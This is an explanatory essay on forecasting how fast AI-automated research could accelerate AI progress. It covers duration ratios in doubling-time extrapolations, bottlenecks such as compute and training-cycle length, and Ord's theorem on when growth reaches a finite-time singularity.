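# Forecasting the speed of AI research: why doubling-time extrapolations are fragile and how bottleneck models change the dates

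## How AI research is done and what "twice as fast" can mean

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of improving AI systems by finding better training methods, writing software, running experiments and training models. People did nearly all of this work until about 2025, but AI systems now do a growing share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If AI helps to build better AI, and the better AI then helps more, progress might keep speeding up. In computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy model, AI systems that do research speed up the computers they run on, and each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before.

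In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. To forecast a date, a forecaster has to know what happens in one round of improvement and what each round uses up.

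### One trip round the research cycle

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model could learn just as much with less computing power if its training examples came in a different order. (This idea is invented to illustrate the usual steps.) She writes the code to try it, or has an AI agent write it, and trains a few small models with and without the change. If the small models improve, she repeats the test on larger ones, because gains can vanish as models get bigger. The change then goes, along with many others, into a large training run, the long computation that produces a new top model. Such runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Staff then refine the model with shorter rounds of training, evaluate it, and start using it to write the code and run the experiments for its successor.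 The cycle time is the calendar time this whole process takes.

Some improvements have a shorter development cycle than others. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, counts any improvement to AI that doesn't need more chips as software. This includes better training algorithms, fine-tuning of a finished model, and better ways to use computing power while the model is answering. Fine-tuning can take days, while a new top model takes months.

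Anthropic has tested how much of the research cycle Claude can do. In one exercise, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster while still passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up; in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. In another exercise, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best achievable one. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, as Anthropic acknowledges. Both exercises cover only the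 middle of the cycle, after someone has chosen a goal and before the large training run.

### What the cycle uses up

Research labour (L) is the thinking and coding, whether done by people or AI. Experiment compute (C) is the computing power used to test ideas. Training compute is used for the final large run, and a company has to divide its chips between experiments and that run. The models also need data to learn from.

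Labour is what AI can supply most directly. How much it supplies depends on the software level (A), meaning the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do with current algorithms. A company at full automation, the point at which AI can do all the work of its human researchers, might have enough chips to run the equivalent of 10,000 of them. If better algorithms double the software level, the same chips do the work of 20,000. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes AI labour as the computing power devoted to it times its efficiency. This puts Good's loop in a form that can be calculated, though Ord points out that it models an explosion of labour and leaves out any rise in intelligence itself. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's present computing power could run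 the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

AI can help design better chips, but Forethought estimates that bringing a new design into production takes many months and building a new factory takes years. This is why much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating through better algorithms alone. In that scenario, progress doesn't have to wait for new factories, but researchers also don't get more chips to run experiments on.

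Data falls somewhere between labour and chips. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, models already get round this by learning from their own successful attempts, which works because a computer can check the answers quickly. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment, and the model can't learn from the attempt until the experiment is finished.

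### When one input holds back the rest

A workshop makes 100 left shoes and 100 right shoes a day. The owner buys a machine that doubles the output of left shoes, but the workshop can make only 100 pairs a day because it still makes 100 right shoes. Right shoes are the binding constraint, meaning the input that limits total output, so adding more of the others helps little. If the owner then triples the output of right shoes, the workshop makes only 200 pairs a day, because left shoes are now the binding constraint.

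In a 2026 note on researcher productivity at Anthropic, Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR uses left and right shoes as an example of inputs that are only useful together, and butter and margarine as an example of inputs that can replace each other. Research labour and experiment compute fall somewhere between these extremes, and much of the disagreement over dates is about where. The bottleneck can also change. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if Claude comes to produce code faster than people can review it.

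### Four things that can be twice as fast

AP (2026) reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. This was the headline result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). "Twice as quickly" could mean at least four things.

"Twice as fast" might mean that researchers work faster. The researcher speed-up is how many times faster they get through all their work, including meetings and thinking, with AI help. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests a way to define this number. If the company lost its AI tools but everyone on its staff became X times faster at everything, the speed-up would be the X at which the company was indifferent to the swap.

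People asked how much AI raises their productivity tend to estimate how much longer their current tasks would take without it, which is an easier question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked both kinds of question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. Part of the gap comes from tasks that people take on only because AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a tenth of the time, but she would never have built one without it. Even the lower figures may be too high, because participants in an earlier METR experiment overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points.

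"Twice as fast" might mean that a company produces more code, which is easy to count but can be misleading. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa uses a standard economic formula to convert the increase in code into a gain in research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI has sped up nothing else, eight times the code gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times the research output. He thinks 2.5 is more realistic because some of the code AI writes is wordy or barely useful. Others at METR dispute his assumptions.

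"Twice as fast" might mean that algorithms improve faster, so the software level takes less time to double. Or it might mean that capabilities improve faster, so models gain as much ability in six months as they used to gain in twelve. The pace of AI progress is how fast capabilities improve compared with a stated earlier period. It depends on the algorithms and on how quickly the company enlarges its training runs.

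Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety report released with the model, says that technical staff put their own productivity gain at about fourfold on average. But the company estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, because promising ideas still need computing power to test them at scale.

Greenblatt's essay supplies arithmetic that shows how a factor of four can shrink like this. He starts by taking the fourfold figure as a true researcher speed-up and holding experiment compute fixed. In his rough formula labour carries a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, so algorithms improve 4^0.55 times as fast, or about 2.15 times. He credits algorithms with about two-thirds of all AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do nothing to enlarge. The pace of AI progress therefore rises to

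2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75.

With 2 in place of 4, the same steps give progress about 1.3 times as fast. On these assumptions, researchers who work twice as fast make a year's worth of progress in a little over nine months. The weights are guesses, and Greenblatt finds any labour weight from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, which gives a range of about 1.15 to 1.4.

Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree about how large the researcher speed-up would have to be to double the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt's formula gives about 5.3 times. Anthropic wrote that it would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one its staff reported, which implies roughly 40 times. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, because Greenblatt doubts that Anthropic's staff survey measured a true researcher speed-up. His own low-confidence guess for the actual speed-up at the time was about 1.55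 times.

Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI help. Anthropic combines the results of hundreds of tests into one capability score and compares the score's recent slope with its earlier slope. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts placed the break. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and credited the gains it could identify to human research. That may well be right, but outsiders have little evidence to judge it by because the company kept the details of the advance confidential.

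### Four kinds of growth

If the pace of research doubles once, progress is faster from then on, but the pace does not keep rising. A quantity that used to double every year and now doubles every six months still grows exponentially, only at a higher rate. Even a one-time speed-up can matter a great deal. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve. In forecasts of runaway progress, each doubling also takes less time than the last.

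The table follows a quantity that starts at 1, under four different rules.

| Rule | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth: add 1 each year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Exponential growth: double each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Faster than exponential: multiply by 2, then 4, then 8, then 16 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Finite-time singularity: each doubling takes half as long as the last | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | no value |

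Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, the calendar time in which the quantity doubles. Under the third rule, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the quantity is still finite at every date. Under the last rule, by contrast, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings occur before the end of year four, and the quantity passes every finite level before that date.

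Forecasters often run the last two rules together, and a common equation encourages them to. It sets the rate of growth proportional to the quantity raised to some power *p*:

dA/dt = k · A^p.

With *p* at 0 growth is constant, with *p* at 1 it is exponential, and with any *p* above 1 it reaches a singularity in finite time. No value of *p* gives the third row of the table. Ord shows that this gap is a quirk of the equation. If A · log A takes the place of A^p, growth outruns every exponential without reaching a singularity. The same is true of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Rising growth rates are therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming.

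A singularity of this kind is a property of a model. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Those who use such curves expect them to fit for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, until growth meets some limit that the equation leaves out. A forecaster also cannot tell from a short run of data which rule growth follows, unless she already has good reason to assume a particular equation. In the table, the singular curve is behind or level with constant growth for the first three years, and it overtakes the third row only in the last two days of the fourth year.

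## Writing out the extrapolation and choosing what doubles

To predict runaway progress within a few years, a forecaster picks a quantity, estimates how long its next doubling will take, and assumes that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Computer scientists were making versions of this argument about the price and speed of computers forty years ago.

### The original forecasts

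Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the price of computing, which was halving about every four years. He credited the fall to the few thousand people who advanced computer science. He argued that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve in two years. People could then buy more artificial scientists at the lower price, and those scientists would make it fall faster still.

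He put this into two equations. Let *c* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on AI hardware. Then

dc/dt = R · x and d(ln x)/dt = k · c.

The first equation converts spending into researchers at the current price. In the second, doubling the size of the community doubles the growth rate of computing power per dollar. Solomonoff set *k* so that people alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. For any positive rate of spending, *c* reaches infinity at a finite date. If a year's spending would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, *c* reaches infinity in about 4.6 years. At a hundredth of that spending, it takes 21.5 years.

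Solomonoff also estimated dates. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion then and $100 million forty years later. From that point, spending $10 million a year would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 more years. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, not literally to infinity.

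"Each doubling takes half as long" fairly summarizes his model only if the doubling quantity is the research community, and only near the infinity point. Computing power per dollar grows near that point as the square of the community's size, so each of its doublings takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. The ratio therefore depends on which quantity a forecaster tracks.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) uses a simpler model, in which computer speed *V* grows exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge *W*. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially with time, as in Moore's law. If computers create all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then V = 1/(1 − t) in Moravec's units. Speed then reaches 2 at time ½, 4 at ¾ and 8 at ⅞. Each doubling takes exactly half as long as the one before, so speed passes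 every finite level before time 1.

His revised note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), drops knowledge and keeps one equation, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which has a singularity at time *n*. The singularity comes at time 1 if the exponent is 2 (*n* = 1) and at time 10 if it is 1.1 (*n* = 10), although both curves start at the same height and slope.

The most quoted version is by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI. He opens *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a revision of a 1996 essay, by asking what happens to the doubling of computing speeds once AIs running on those computers do the research. His answer, preserved in a mailing-list post that the economist Robin Hanson quoted and replied to, is that computing power doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Once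 the researchers run on machines twice as fast, the next doubling takes one calendar year, the one after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three. These doublings follow the last rule in the earlier table of growth rules, so Yudkowsky had computing power going to infinity four years after the machine researchers matched human ones.

Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument that it doubles every two subjective years. Both objections apply equally to the forecasts of 2026.

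### The duration ratio

The halving is one case of a more general rule. Let *d* be the length of the first doubling and *s* the duration ratio, the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. The total time for all the doublings is

T = d + ds + ds² + ds³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *s* gives the same series without its first term:

sT = ds + ds² + ds³ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves T − sT = d, so

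T = d / (1 − s).

This holds for any *s* below 1. Yudkowsky's figures give 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years. At *s* = 1, every doubling takes as long as the first, and the total time grows without limit.

A hypothetical company reaches full automation in month 0 and gets no more chips. At its pace on that day, its software level (A) would take 12 months to double. The target is ten doublings, which multiply A by 1,024. If the company's chips could do the work of 10,000 researchers in month 0, they could do the work of about 10 million at the target.

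To keep the sums simple, suppose that the pace at the start of each doubling holds until that doubling ends. The halving forecast then reaches the target in 24 months. If every small gain sped up the research immediately, growth would follow Moravec's first curve and the forecast would reach the target in about 17 months.

| Duration ratio (s) | Limit for all doublings | Time to ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
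|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 24 months | 17 hours |
| 0.7 | 40 months | 39 months | 15 days |
| 0.9 | 120 months | 78 months | 4.6 months |
| 1 | never | 120 months | 12 months |
| 1.1 | never | 191 months | 28 months |

A singularity and a thousandfold gain are different events. At *s* = 1 the company reaches its thousandfold gain after ten years, even though the curve has no singularity. At *s* = 0.9 the curve has a singularity after ten years, and the company reaches the thousandfold gain three and a half years before it.

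The total is also much more sensitive to *s* when *s* is high. Raising *s* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds six months to the limit, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten years. In the halving case, most of the gain comes at the end. The first four doublings take 22 and a half months, and the other six take the last six weeks.

### The 2026 version

The best-known recent extrapolation is Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra, a researcher at METR, published it the day after METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Her subtitle says that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. She already estimates that AI speeds up researchers about tenfold. By default, she expects more capable AI to speed them up further, so that they build more capable AI sooner.

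The halving series shows how an extrapolation can give such an early date. Suppose one step is the amount of progress that used to take 12 months. At twice the old pace, the next step takes 6 months. If every step doubles the pace again, the following ones take 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, and all of them together fit into 12 months. This is only a back-of-the-envelope reconstruction, but it shows how much the date depends on the duration ratio *s*. Starting from the same 6-month step, the total is 20 months if *s* is 0.7 and five years if *s* is 0.9.

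The measured doubling matters less than that. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With *s* held at one half, that whole range only moves the end of the series from about 18 months to about 8 months.

Cotra's forecast date depends on the "if" in her subtitle. She did not work on METR's assessment and has not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and she calls her tenfold figure very uncertain. She also points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Unless computing power grows faster too, AI help has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace. This last point counts against the naive extrapolation, because a company could get steadily more help from AI without its progress accelerating any further.

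Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, expects that a twofold speed-up this year may soon become fourfold and then eightfold. The growth path depends on the timing of these doublings. If each comes a year after the last, growth outruns every exponential but never reaches a singularity. If each comes after the same amount of progress, the result is the halving series. Linch estimates that superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling was a one-time jump, and that compounding makes 2027 plausible, one or two years earlier.

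Forecasts that sound alike may also have different end points. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz's (2026) own naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or some bottleneck could intervene. Lifland and colleagues use a detailed model and expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, by which they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. That is close to month 0 of the invented company's timetable. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually dispute the next step, from automated AI research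 to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, and the findings give them no reason to change their minds about it.

### Why a few early doublings cannot fix the ratio

A forecaster could try to measure *s* by timing two doublings, dividing the length of the second by the length of the first, and putting the result into the formula.

Suppose the first doubling took 12 months and the second took 9. Then *s* is 0.75, and the whole series ends 48 months after it began. Now suppose the forecaster misdated the end of the first doubling by one month, which is easy to do when new models come out only every few months. The series ends after 34 months if the doublings really took 13 and 8 months, and after 121 months if they took 11 and 10. The error grows this much because the total for two measured doublings d₁ and d₂ is d₁² / (d₁ − d₂), so the forecaster is dividing by the difference between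 two similar numbers.

Even if the dates were perfect, a larger problem would remain, because the ratio might not stay the same. Suppose the first doubling took exactly 12 months and the second exactly 6. Two explanations fit those 18 months. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the company reaches ten doublings in month 24. If instead the company adopted a much better way of training models after the first doubling, and every doubling since then takes 6 months, it reaches ten doublings in month 66.

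METR's finding has the same limitation. It compares the average pace of one period with that of an earlier one, so it doesn't give the ratio between one doubling and the next, and it can't show whether the next doubling will be shorter again.

More data would help, but if the halving forecast is right, most of it will arrive late. After three doublings, a forecaster has only two ratios to compare, and the invented company is already in month 21 of 24. So she has to base most of her estimate of *s* on knowledge of how research works.

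### What has to be true for the ratio to be one half

After the first doubling, the company's chips can do twice as much research labour (L). The second doubling takes half as long only if twice the labour makes progress twice as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. If some of the gain is lost at any link, *s* rises.

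One requirement is that labour determines the pace of research. The company has twice the labour but no more experiment compute (C), so if its researchers mostly wait for experiments, doubling their number changes little. Davidson thinks that a twofold speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. Tadepalli doubts that the speed-up rules out even those versions. He argues that a company with more productive researchers would sensibly give them more chips for experiments, and he expects that extra experiment compute explains about as much of Anthropic's acceleration as AI help does. If he is right, a company with a fixed stock of chips can't count on the same acceleration. This kind of objection is about as old as Yudkowsky's forecast. A day after Hanson's reply, Leitl (1996) pointed out on the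 same mailing list that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data in and out of memory, was hardly rising.

The halving forecast also assumes that speed turns fully into progress, but twice as many AI researchers may duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* isolates this question with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers get computers from years in the future, sealed so that they learn nothing from the design. The question is how much faster they would produce the next generation of chips. The halving forecast requires them to speed up in proportion to the computers, which is hard to believe of human engineers, who still have to think and hold meetings. It is more plausible for AI researchers, whose thinking itself runs on the computers. Solomonoff suspected that the returns would be more than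 proportional, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to each other. On his view, *s* could be below one half.

The halving also requires that ideas get no harder to find, so that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last. In a 1999 mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hal Finney objected to Moravec's equations because he expected diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. Someone replied, complaining that such equations were an attempt to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

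The ratio *s* in the table follows from this requirement. If the second doubling needs 1.4 times as much research as the first, and the company does research twice as fast, the second doubling takes 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 times as long. If it needs 1.8 times as much, *s* is 0.9. If it needs twice as much, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed and *s* is 1.

Finally, the halving forecast requires that no step have a minimum length. Its tenth doubling takes 17 hours, while large training runs now take months. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a study from Forethought, treats long training runs and fixed computing power for experiments as two major obstacles. It finds plausible ways around both, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient and could make them progressively shorter. However, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*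 shows that a singularity is possible only if the cycle time shrinks towards zero, so any workaround would have to be very effective.

### What doubles

Hanson's other objection, that computer power is not smartness, is about what the vertical axis measures. Two forecasters who agree on all the facts about the same AI systems can still get different duration ratios if they choose different measures.

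In chess, for example, the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result. Leaving draws aside, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of ten to one, and a player 120 points above has odds of about two to one. Elo is therefore a logarithm of relative strength. If a chess program gains 60 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, doubling every two years. Doubling an Elo rating means very little, because the zero of the scale is a convention. Going from 1,400 to 2,800 multiplies the odds by more than 3,000, but the same improvement would not be a doubling if the zero were set elsewhere.

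METR's headline figure is based on a similar index, Anthropic's combined capability score, which is an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A fixed gain in points multiplies a model's odds of solving a given problem by a fixed factor, so gaining points twice as fast halves the time the odds take to double. If the new rate then holds steady, every later doubling takes equally long, and *s* is 1.

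Switching between strength and its logarithm changes the doubling times but can't create or remove a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity on the same date. Switching to some other measures can create one.

The most important case is METR's task time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time skilled people need to complete it, and its tasks are mostly in software. A system that succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two hours has a time horizon of two hours. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this measure can go to infinity when reliability merely reaches 100%.

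Suppose a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If the chance is 10%, its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is about 6.6 hours. At 1% the horizon is about 69 hours, and at 0.1% it is about 690. At zero, no task is long enough to bring the success rate down to one half, so the horizon is infinite. That last improvement removes only one mistake per thousand hours. It would be very useful, but the system need not have become any better at having ideas. A time-horizon curve that bends upwards towards a vertical line may therefore show only that a system is learning to catch its own mistakes.

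The time horizon has been doubling faster. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. Its revised test, Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and came into use in early 2026, puts the doubling time at about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and at about three months for those released in 2025 alone. The duration ratio compares each doubling with the one before it, and many doublings lie between the seven-month and four-month estimates. If the doubling time fell smoothly from seven months to four over six doublings, the ratio would be about 0.91, and the formula would put the singularity 45 months away. Simply dividing four by seven treats the two estimates as consecutive doublings, which gives a ratio of 0.57 and a singularity in a little over nine months.

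The fall may not have been smooth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. The paper fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola with a singularity. It fitted every curve to the earlier data only and checked how well it predicted the following months, which is a fairer test than checking how closely a curve matches the data used to fit it.

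Three of the four measures had accelerated. Across those three, two straight lines predicted best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. For the time horizon, a straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time, so this fit describes a single drop in the doubling time, with *s* at 1 before and after it. On any one measure, though, several curves that keep accelerating predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it cannot determine the growth rate precisely.

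On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not targeted those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and AI companies have concentrated their training. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

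The software level avoids some of these problems. It has a true zero, so a doubling always means the same thing. It also feeds directly into research labour, so a forecaster can trace how one doubling affects the next. But it leaves out any rise in intelligence. Ten million AI researchers of today's ability are not the same as one that is far more able than any person. To turn a date for the thousandfold gain into a date for superintelligence, a forecaster has to explain how that gain would lead to superintelligence.

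## Checking how short a research cycle can become

In the halving forecast, the tenth doubling takes 17 hours. A company that needs three months to train a new model can't keep to that schedule unless its research cycle shrinks along with the doubling time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published in August 2026, Toby Ord treats the length of the cycle as a separate quantity, which he calls the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Most recent models of runaway progress leave it out, and Ord shows that including it makes a singularity much harder to reach.

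### From a smooth curve to separate steps

Ord starts from the usual growth equation, dA/dt = k · A^p. (He writes the exponent as *r*, a letter that other papers use for the returns to research.) A small gain dA takes a time equal to dA divided by the growth rate at that level. Adding up these times over the whole climb gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA / (k · A^p), from the starting level to infinity.

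If *k* and the starting level are both 1, the total time is 1/(p − 1) for any *p* above 1. At *p* = 2, the curve goes to infinity at time 1. At *p* = 1 or below, the total time has no limit.

This equation assumes that every tiny improvement speeds up research immediately, but real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve describes such short steps well, but the steps in AI research can last months.

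His second version therefore moves in steps of equal length:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n).

If f(A) is A² (*p* = 2), a quantity that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is faster than any exponential, but the quantity is still finite after any number of steps because each step adds a finite amount. If each step takes one unit of time, the stepped quantity has only reached 2 when the smooth curve reaches infinity.

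### The theorem and its proof

Ord's third version lets the steps vary in length. Let T_n be the time that cycle *n* takes and ΔA_n the amount it adds to A. The quantity has a singularity if, and only if, two things are true: the cycle times add up to a finite total, and the gains add up without limit. In symbols,

ΣT_n < ∞ and ΣΔA_n = ∞.

To prove it, suppose first that both conditions hold, and pick any level of A. The gains add up without limit, so a finite number of cycles takes A past that level. Those cycles take less than the total time, because more cycles always follow. A therefore passes every level before a fixed date.

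If either condition fails, there is no singularity. If the cycle times add up without limit, only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total.

The halving forecast meets both conditions if each doubling takes one cycle, since 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24 months. The gains don't need to grow, because a company whose cycles shrank in the same way but which added only a fixed amount each cycle would also reach a singularity in month 24.

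Far exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, cycle *n* takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, because the cycle times shrink too slowly to have a finite total. In the second, cycle *n* takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. The cycle times add up to about 100 years, and A grows without limit in that time, so there is a singularity. If A starts at 1 in both examples, after 25 months it has more than 600 digits in the first and is about 3 in the second.

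The theorem is therefore a poor guide to danger. A forecaster can use it to check whether extrapolating a curve to a vertical asymptote is justified, but a process that fails this test can still stay ahead of one that passes it over the whole period that matters.

### Why a shrinking doubling time is not enough

Forecasters usually track the doubling time, which mixes the length of a cycle with the size of its gain. A cycle that takes two seconds and quadruples a quantity has the same doubling time as one that takes a second and doubles it. In general, the average doubling time within a cycle is

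D_n = T_n / log₂(A_n / A_(n−1)).

Suppose every cycle takes exactly three months, but the gains grow from 2-fold to 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold.

| Cycle | Ends in month | Gain | Level reached | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2× | 2 | 3 months |
| 2 | 6 | 4× | 8 | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 9 | 16× | 128 | 23 days |
| 4 | 12 | 256× | 32,768 | 11 days |

The doubling time halves with every cycle and approaches zero, but the level stays finite. Each cycle contains twice as many doublings as the last, at half the length, so every cycle takes three months. The level is 8 in month 6 and has 77 digits after two years. A forecaster who saw the first two doubling times, 3 months and 1.5 months, might put *s* = ½ into the formula d / (1 − s) and wrongly predict a singularity in month 6. With that value, the formula applies only if the doubling time halves after every doubling, but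 here it halves after every cycle.

Two other papers reach the same conclusion with equations in which improvements feed back after a delay. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a model in which software initially doubles roughly every four and a half months. If feedback is instant, software reaches infinity in under 17 months under their illustrative settings. They prove that any fixed delay before an improvement starts to help, however short, removes the singularity, no matter how high the returns to research are. Software still outgrows every exponential if returns are high enough for growth to accelerate.

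*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) examines how far extra researchers or computing power can make up for a long research cycle. The model has a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. When it is above 1, a small gain in capability leads to a larger one a cycle later. More research effort speeds up this amplification, but only up to a limit that depends on the reproduction number and the cycle time. With a reproduction number of 2 and a three-month cycle, the effect of an early gain can at most double every three months, no matter how much effort a company adds. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or get more out of each one. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also distinguishes between the two, because a larger gain in one generation of AI doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

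### How long real cycles last

Research cycles vary in length, and Ord puts the range at seconds to decades. An AI system can rewrite a scaffold, the software that gives a model instructions and tools, in seconds. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, is at the long end of his range. The table combines Ord's range with Forethought's estimates for the steps in between.

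| What AI improves | Time for one cycle | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Seconds and up | Little left to shorten |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | Days to months | Smaller updates, quicker checking of answers |
| Pretraining of a new top model | About three months | More efficient algorithms, smaller runs |
| Chip design | Many months | Designs that existing factories can make without refitting |
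| Chip factories | Years | Faster construction methods |

Short and long research cycles have trouble meeting different conditions of the theorem. A scaffold that keeps rewriting itself could go through many cycles in a day, but Ord expects the gains to dry up quickly if the model inside never changes, which would make their total finite. Pretraining can add much more because it changes the model itself, but nobody knows how to make its cycle time approach zero.

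A company will work on the quick improvements first. Forethought expects companies to move on to slower ones as the quick ones run out, while also trying to make the slow ones faster. If the shift to slower improvements outweighs the speedup, the typical cycle gets longer as progress continues, whereas a singularity requires it to get shorter.

Overlapping training runs can produce better models more often, but it doesn't shorten each research cycle. If a company started a new run every week, it could get a better model every week, yet an idea that went into one of those runs would still have to wait three months before the resulting model could help with research.

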